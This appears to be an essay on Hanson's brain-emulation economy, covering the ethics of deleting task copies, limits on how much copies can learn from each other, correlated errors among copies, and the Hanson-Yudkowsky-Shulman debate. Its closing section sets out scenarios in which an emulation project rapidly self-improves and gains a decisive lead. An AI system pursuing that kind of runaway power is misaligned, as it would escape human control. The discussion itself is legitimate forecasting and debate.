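The obvious moral objection to task copies is that ending one looks a lot like killing a person. The copy has the researcher's hopes, friendships and fears, and the clan ends her because a fresh copy would make better use of the hardware. If each task takes a copy an hour of her own time and copies run at a thousand times human speed, one machine will end a copy every 3.6 seconds, or nearly nine million a year.

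Hanson says that ems wouldn't see the end of a task copy as death, but as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Under certain sedatives, a patient can talk to the surgeon during an operation and remember nothing of it the next day, and hardly anyone thinks a person has died. But the patient can look forward to waking up and going home, while a task copy five minutes from her end can look forward only to someone very like her carrying on. Whether that is enough depends on what she thinks matters in survival.

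In his reply, Hanson also mainly predicts how ems will feel. Their feelings may not be good evidence of whether ending copies is wrong, because if the people most comfortable with being ended are the ones copied, the economy will soon be full of people who are comfortable with it.

Experience would also mislead task copies. Suppose the researcher makes a task copy every morning for a year. She then remembers 365 mornings on which she made a copy and carried on, and none on which she ended, because the copies who ended left no memories. The copy made the next morning has the same memories, so her experience suggests that other copies end and she will carry on, even though she is the one who will end this time.

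A better argument for task copies is that they don't reduce the total amount of experience. Eight hours of hardware time can run one worker for an eight-hour day or eight copies for an hour each. The eight copies might even have a better time, since they all start rested. Ending a copy after an hour would also destroy few memories or friendships, far fewer than ending one after a year. So the moral case against ending a copy gets stronger with time, as does the economic case for keeping her.

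Treating a task copy badly while she runs is still wrong, because an hour of pain is bad even if nobody remembers it. In his Econlib review of Hanson's book, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't use pain or the threat of death to make ems work harder. Hanson argues in the book that pain must be a poor way to motivate skilled workers, because employers today hardly ever use it. Caplan answers that they don't use it because free workers would quit. Task copies would be especially easy to mistreat, since they have nowhere to go and won't be around to complain afterwards. If ems record their lives, as Hanson expects, clans could protect task copies by keeping the recordings.

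A clan that was unsure about the ethics could store each task copy instead of deleting her. If ems can save a snapshot every five minutes, they can save one more at the end of each hour-long task. But a stored copy has no experiences unless somebody restarts her, and a clan with millions of nearly identical snapshots would have little reason to restart any particular one.

The clan could also let her retire at a very slow speed. If its savings doubled every month, as Hanson expects the economy to, and hardware prices stayed the same, running her indefinitely at a thousandth of human speed would cost about as much as her hour of work. This would double the price of a one-hour task, wiping out most or all of the savings that made task copies attractive. And if the age of ems lasted two years, she would experience only about seventeen and a half hours of it.

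## How much a population of copies can know and do together

A clan's chemist and statistician can still teach each other, even though the clan cannot merge what they have learned. Teaching works however far two copies have drifted, because the student's own brain works out how to store what she learns. How much one member can know therefore depends on how fast she can learn from the others and how many years she can keep learning.

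### How fast people take in information

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, although their senses collect about a billion. Streaming high-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second (Zimmer, 2024, *The New York Times*).

The figure of 10 bits a second includes only information that changes the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. A very fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes isn't counted, because the text comes out the same. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to physical skill, since the signals that keep the typist upright and steer her fingers probably carry far more information.

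The estimate also describes how fast people use information, not how much they remember. Landauer estimated that people remember two bits a second, or about 42 million bits over the chemist's year. The statistician would need 73 days to take those in at 10 bits a second, if she forgot none of them, and a full year at two bits a second.

Good teaching can be faster than that, but only because the teacher leaves things out. The chemist's 42 million bits include her lunches, her colleagues' birthdays and months of experiments that failed for uninteresting reasons. In a tenth of a year the statistician could retain about 4 million bits, roughly the content of two or three long textbooks. A faster connection between the copies wouldn't help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* mentions Zheng and Meister's half-serious suggestion that typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels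 might one day be about as fast as making a phone call.

### One copy who learns everything

Suppose 101 copies each spend a year learning something different, and a good teacher can pass on a year's findings in a tenth of a year. One copy then needs 10 subjective years to learn what the other hundred learned. At a thousand times human speed, this takes less than four days. The technician can then duplicate her as often as the clan likes, so no other copy has to repeat the lessons.

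With 10,000 copies, she would need about 1,000 subjective years. The clan could easily wait, since only one calendar year would pass. But if Hanson's limit of a few centuries is right, she would become too inflexible to keep learning long before she finished.

The table compares a copy who learns from the others with one who discovers everything herself. The third column includes the first year, when all the copies are doing research.

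| Copies | Discovering everything alone | Learning from the others | Clock time for learning from the others, at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 years | 2 years | 18 hours |
| 101 | 101 years | 11 years | 4 days |
| 1,001 | 1,001 years | 101 years | 5 weeks |
| 10,001 | 10,001 years | 1,001 years | 1 year |

The copies can share the research, but for one mind to know everything, a single copy has to do all the studying. However many copies the clan uses, that mind can reach this point at most ten times as fast as it would have alone. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, which says that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share.

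By the same figures, she can keep up with at most ten copies who are still making discoveries, and only if she does nothing but attend lessons. If there are a hundred, she falls 90 copy-years further behind every year.

Passing the lessons up through a hierarchy avoids this problem only if someone leaves out more detail. Suppose 10,000 specialists form 100 groups, and one copy in each group learns what the rest of her group knows. Each of the 100 leaders has about a century of findings to pass on, which makes a ten-year course, so the copy at the top needs about 1,000 years to take all 100 courses. If the leaders cut each course to one year, she can finish in 100 years, but she learns only a tenth of the detail. The head of a large research organisation already relies on summaries like these.

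The figure of a tenth is invented, and the real fraction must vary a lot. Students now learn in a year or two the calculus that mathematicians took generations to work out, so the fraction can be far below a tenth for old, well-organised knowledge. A knack for spotting a bad reaction may take almost as long to teach as it took to develop. If teaching findings took a hundredth of the time needed to discover them, one copy could learn 10,000 copy-years of findings in a century, which is within Hanson's limit.

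### The growing distance to the frontier

Textbooks don't seem to have kept up with the growth of knowledge so far. The economist Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but either choice reduces what each of them can do alone, so they have to rely more on teams. In a large dataset on inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all increased over time. Specialisation and teamwork also appeared greater in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge. In a 2005 working paper, Jones wrote that the same model can also explain why doctorates have become longer and academics collaborate more.

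The trend also appears among the most successful innovators. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones 2010) found that the average age at which people produce notable inventions and ideas rose steadily over the past century, and that innovators are now productive for a smaller part of their lives. Other changes, such as the way governments fund research, may also have contributed, but changes that affected all fields equally can't easily explain the differences between them.

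A clan could make this education much cheaper by training one copy and duplicating her. But the training would use up just as many of her flexible years, and every duplicate would start work with that many fewer left.

In a simple model, a clan puts one copy at a time on a problem, each copy has 200 useful years, and she must learn everything her predecessors found before she can add to it. Learning the findings takes a tenth as long as the research did. The first copy does 200 years of research. The second spends 20 years learning and has 180 left, and the third spends 38 years learning and has 162 left. Each copy adds 10% less than the one before, so the total approaches 2,000 years of research but never reaches it. Jones's inventors avoid this limit by not learning everything, and a clan could do the same.

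### What specialists can do together

A car company can build cars even though nobody in it knows how to make every part. Likewise, a clan of 10,000 specialists could together know far more than any member could learn, provided each could find the right colleague when needed. The limit on how much one mind can learn matters only for work that the specialists cannot divide.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds together greatly outperform any existing group, from quality superintelligence, in which a single mind thinks far better than a human does. His third kind is a human-like mind running much faster. He thinks collective intelligence does best on problems that people can break into parts and solve in parallel. A population of copies would be collectively intelligent in this sense, but each copy would still think like the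 original researcher.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses a 1999 chess game to show what large groups lack. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky thinks the team played far better than its best member could have alone, but its members could communicate only in words. None of them could analyse a position, copy that state of mind into a hundred others to explore different variations, and then combine the findings in one mind. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

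A clan could do the first half of what Yudkowsky describes. One copy studies a chess position, a technician makes a hundred copies of her, and each examines a different reply. The clan could not do the second half, combining their discoveries in one mind, because that would require merging. This would hardly matter in chess, because a copy can report "that loses a rook in six moves" and her colleagues can check it in a minute. Testing thousands of possible catalysts or searching a program for errors would also be easy to divide, because each copy's result is short and easy to check. Work is hard to divide if a copy's main result is a feel for the subject, or if one decision affects all the others, as in designing a constitution.

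Work is also hard to divide when nobody knows which facts belong together. Sotala and Valpola's example was a link between economics and physics that only someone who knew both would notice. A clan could search for such links by covering every pair of subjects. With 101 specialists, there are 5,050 pairs. The technician starts one copy per pair from the specialists' snapshots, and each copy takes a five-week course in the other subject, so that every pair has a mind that knows both. This takes 505 copy-years, about five times as much as the original research, but only 53 minutes at a thousand times human speed.

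Larger searches would quickly take much more work. Covering every set of three subjects would take about 33,000 copy-years, and covering every pair among 10,000 subjects would take 5 million copy-years, so the clan would probably choose only the most promising combinations. But each copy would need only a few months of lessons, so the length of her useful life would not limit the search.

The limit matters most for a problem that requires one mind to hold more findings than a single copy could absorb, which is about 2,000 copy-years' worth. Nobody can point to such a problem. Human science has come this far with minds that each had a few decades of learning, but a problem that needed much more might seem simply too hard to us, or we might not have noticed it.

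Merging would not necessarily produce quality superintelligence either. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt told Hanson that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, and that a mind with room for a hundred would see links between ideas that nobody has seen. A merged researcher with a thousand years of learning might still be able to hold only about seven items at once.

### Asking many copies for their opinion

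For some questions, such as what a rival will do next year, the clan can't check an answer in time. Averaging the answers of a thousand copies would help less than it would if their errors were independent, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Independent errors would largely cancel, since some guesses would be too high and others too low.

Suppose all the copies are equally accurate on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging *N* estimates multiplies the expected squared error of one copy by (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. For independent judges, the multiplier would be 1/*N*. So *N* copies are worth

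*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. If *r* is 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation of errors | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The nearest thing to asking fresh copies is asking one person more than once. Vul and Pashler (2008) had people answer general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses had a smaller mean squared error than either guess alone. Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008) gives figures from *The Economist* for the study, in which 428 people answered eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Averaging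 improved accuracy by 6.5% when the second guess came immediately and by 16% when it came three weeks later. Zwaan (2014) describes a replication with Flemish psychology students in which averaging also helped, with and without the delay.

If those percentages are reductions in squared error and both guesses were about equally good, the correlation between their errors was about 0.87 in the immediate test and 0.68 after three weeks. Averaging an unlimited number of such guesses would then be only as accurate as averaging guesses from about 1.1 independent judges in the immediate test, or 1.5 after three weeks.

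Three competitions with real prizes produced similar results on a much larger scale. People guessed how many objects a container held, and many guessed more than once. Averaging one person's guesses helped, but the average of many guesses by the same person was hardly ever better than the average of two guesses by different people. If two people's errors don't tend to cancel out, they are worth at most two independent judges, and less if they share some mistakes. By the formula, if endless guesses by one person are worth no more than two independent judges, the errors in those guesses must have a correlation of at least 0.5.

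This limit exists because averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from guess to guess. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* fits the error of *t* averaged guesses with the curve *a*/*t* + *b*. As *t* grows, *a*/*t* shrinks but *b* stays the same. For copies, *b* would include everything the researcher had wrong at the branch point.

Fresh copies might do somewhat better than one person guessing repeatedly, since a person may remember her first guess and stay close to it. Copies who have drifted should do even better. The chemist and the statistician have spent a year reading different books and talking to different people, so they will make different mistakes on many questions. But both would probably still be wrong about anything they misunderstood at university and have not thought about since.

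Drift therefore makes copies more useful as judges but harder to merge. If a clan of a thousand merged all its members every hour, they would all give nearly the same answer to everything. A clan that wants a second opinion should ask the copy who has been away longest or, better, somebody from another clan. Ten strangers with a correlation of 0.1 are more useful as judges than a million copies with a correlation of 0.5. This would be one good reason for em work teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, as Hanson expects them to.

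The clan should also collect the copies' answers before letting them talk. The abstract of *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* reports an experiment in which people who learned one another's estimates grew more confident and their opinions became less varied, but the group did not become more accurate. Teaching may have the same side effect, because when the chemist teaches the statistician chemistry, she also passes on her mistakes about it.

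### Whether this is really a ceiling

Nothing the clan does should change how many subjective years a copy can keep learning. Running copies faster does not raise that limit, but it does give the clan a way to avoid merging. Suppose the clan has enough hardware to run the chemist and the statistician for a year. If cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, it could instead run one copy at twice the speed for the same price. She would spend one subjective year on chemistry and another on statistics, and finish on the same day as the two specialists, with both subjects in one brain. If a copy has 200 useful years, one very fast copy could replace 200 one-year specialists, and nobody would have to teach her what the others knew. Beyond that, the clan would need several copies, and they would have to teach each other a lot.

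Running faster helps less when the work has to wait for the outside world. A reaction that takes 12 hours lasts 500 subjective days for a chemist running at a thousand times human speed. Pausing her avoids wasting those days, but the result comes no sooner. Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, says that Amdahl's law limits what extra thinking time can do for science, though he thinks emulations could avoid most of the other drawbacks. Yudkowsky notes that most laboratories shut at night, which suggests that they are short of researchers' thinking time rather than equipment. Astronomers and particle physicists, however, schedule every minute of their machines' time. A clan would therefore gain most from speed in subjects like mathematics.

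Selection could raise the limit on how much one copy can learn. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says a clan could try variations in biology and education, then fill all its hardware with copies of any version that worked. A copy who learned from teachers twice as fast and stayed flexible for twice as long could absorb four times as much.

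Tools could have a larger effect. Hanson told Rutt that people have already extended their memories with written records, audio and video. A copy with a good library doesn't have to remember every boiling point, and an AI system that pools its own copies' learning might answer questions that no member of the clan could. But the copy still has to know enough to ask the right question and understand the answer. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who cannot grasp linear algebra but has an endless paper tape. In principle, she could use the tape to simulate a great mathematician by hand, and the simulation would understand linear algebra while she still didn't.

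There is probably a limit to what one unmodified human mind can learn, but better teaching, selection and tools can all raise it, and the clan can accomplish a great deal without any member reaching it. Adding more copies may bring smaller and smaller gains, but "ceiling" is too strong a word for the clan as a whole.

### How quickly a population of copies would gain power

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 blog debate in which Shulman also took part. Much of it concerns politics and war, but the participants also disagreed about how far a group of copies could get ahead by learning.

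Shulman describes a project that has just made emulation cheaper than hiring engineers. It runs its best engineer at high speed until she has learned whatever she lacks, then makes millions of copies of her to improve the emulation software. The improvements make copies cheaper to run, so the project can run more of them, who make further improvements. He writes *s* for the number of researcher-years that people have spent on the design, *h* for the amount of hardware, and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

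growth of *s* per year = *h* × *e*

where *e* rises as *s* does. With too little hardware, progress slows to a crawl. With ten times more than it takes to keep up a steady pace, Shulman expects an immediate explosion of improvement.

The equation adds up everyone's researcher-years as if the project could use all of them equally well. This is partly reasonable, because an engineer who finds a shortcut can write it into the software, and every copy then needs less computing power to run, even if it never understands the shortcut. The clan has to teach only what later researchers need to know. But a million copies of one engineer will think of the same shortcuts, and some of what they learn will never get into the software.

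The effect of these losses depends on how they grow with the number of researchers. Suppose *e* is proportional to *s*, so that with full pooling *s* doubles every month. If only a tenth of each researcher-year is useful to the others, *s* still grows exponentially, but doubles every ten months. If instead researchers achieve only as much as the square root of their number would without overlap, so that a million do the work of a thousand, *s* grows roughly with the square of time. Progress would still speed up, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

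Yudkowsky believes human science is much closer to the second case. He thinks science has progressed at a fairly constant rate despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, though he admits that the sociology of science is not really his field. He also suspects that human institutions are partly to blame, in which case a well-run clan might do better. In the debate, he calls Hanson's world of emulations "just more of the same but faster". He expects improving the design of minds to achieve the most, making them faster or larger to achieve less, and adding more of them to achieve the least.

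He also considers how much copies would gain from pooling their knowledge better. Humans may have gained most of the benefit when they first learned to pass on any knowledge. In that case, a population that shared everything perfectly might not be much more capable than one that shares a little. But he points out that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech. If humans have so far gained only a small part of the possible benefit, copies who could transfer whole skills would be far ahead of copies who can only talk.

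Hanson doubts that one project would get far ahead. He expects a few large savings in the cost of emulation early on, then many small ones that are harder to find. He cites Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and linked documents in 1968 and hoped to use better tools to build even better ones. The team had the main ideas long before others did but never came close to dominating the industry. Hanson thinks this is because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He expects rival projects to learn from one another through leaks, and the whole economy to settle into a new, much faster rate of growth.

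Shulman replies that companies and armies often keep secrets for months. He asks Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that run at a thousand times human speed for a month. Those copies would do about 80 million years of work. This plan needs very little merging, because nearly all the shared learning happens before the split. But the later work must divide well among the copies, because no copy could learn more than a tiny part of what the others found.

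Salamon similarly points out that the United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear weapon, and that a four-year lead would give emulations running at a thousand times human speed 4,000 subjective years. By Hanson's estimate, no mind stays flexible for that long. If the project used one researcher at a time, and each had 200 useful years but first had to learn everything already known, the twentieth would have only 27 years left for new research. A team that divided the subject could do far more. Salamon also doubts that a world of emulations would last, because emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than human researchers could. Shulman likewise expects emulations to work on such an AI, and a clan that succeeded would no longer depend on human brains that cannot merge.

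Copying would also make Hanson's leaks more dangerous to a leading clan. A rival that steals a snapshot of the clan's best-trained engineer can make a million copies of her the same afternoon, while recruiting a human engineer adds only one employee who can teach what she knows. If the clan has taught one copy everything, a single theft is enough to end its lead. If it has divided the knowledge among 10,000 specialists, a thief who takes one of them gets only what that specialist knows. A clan worried about theft may therefore prefer not to pool its knowledge in one mind, even if it finds a way to.
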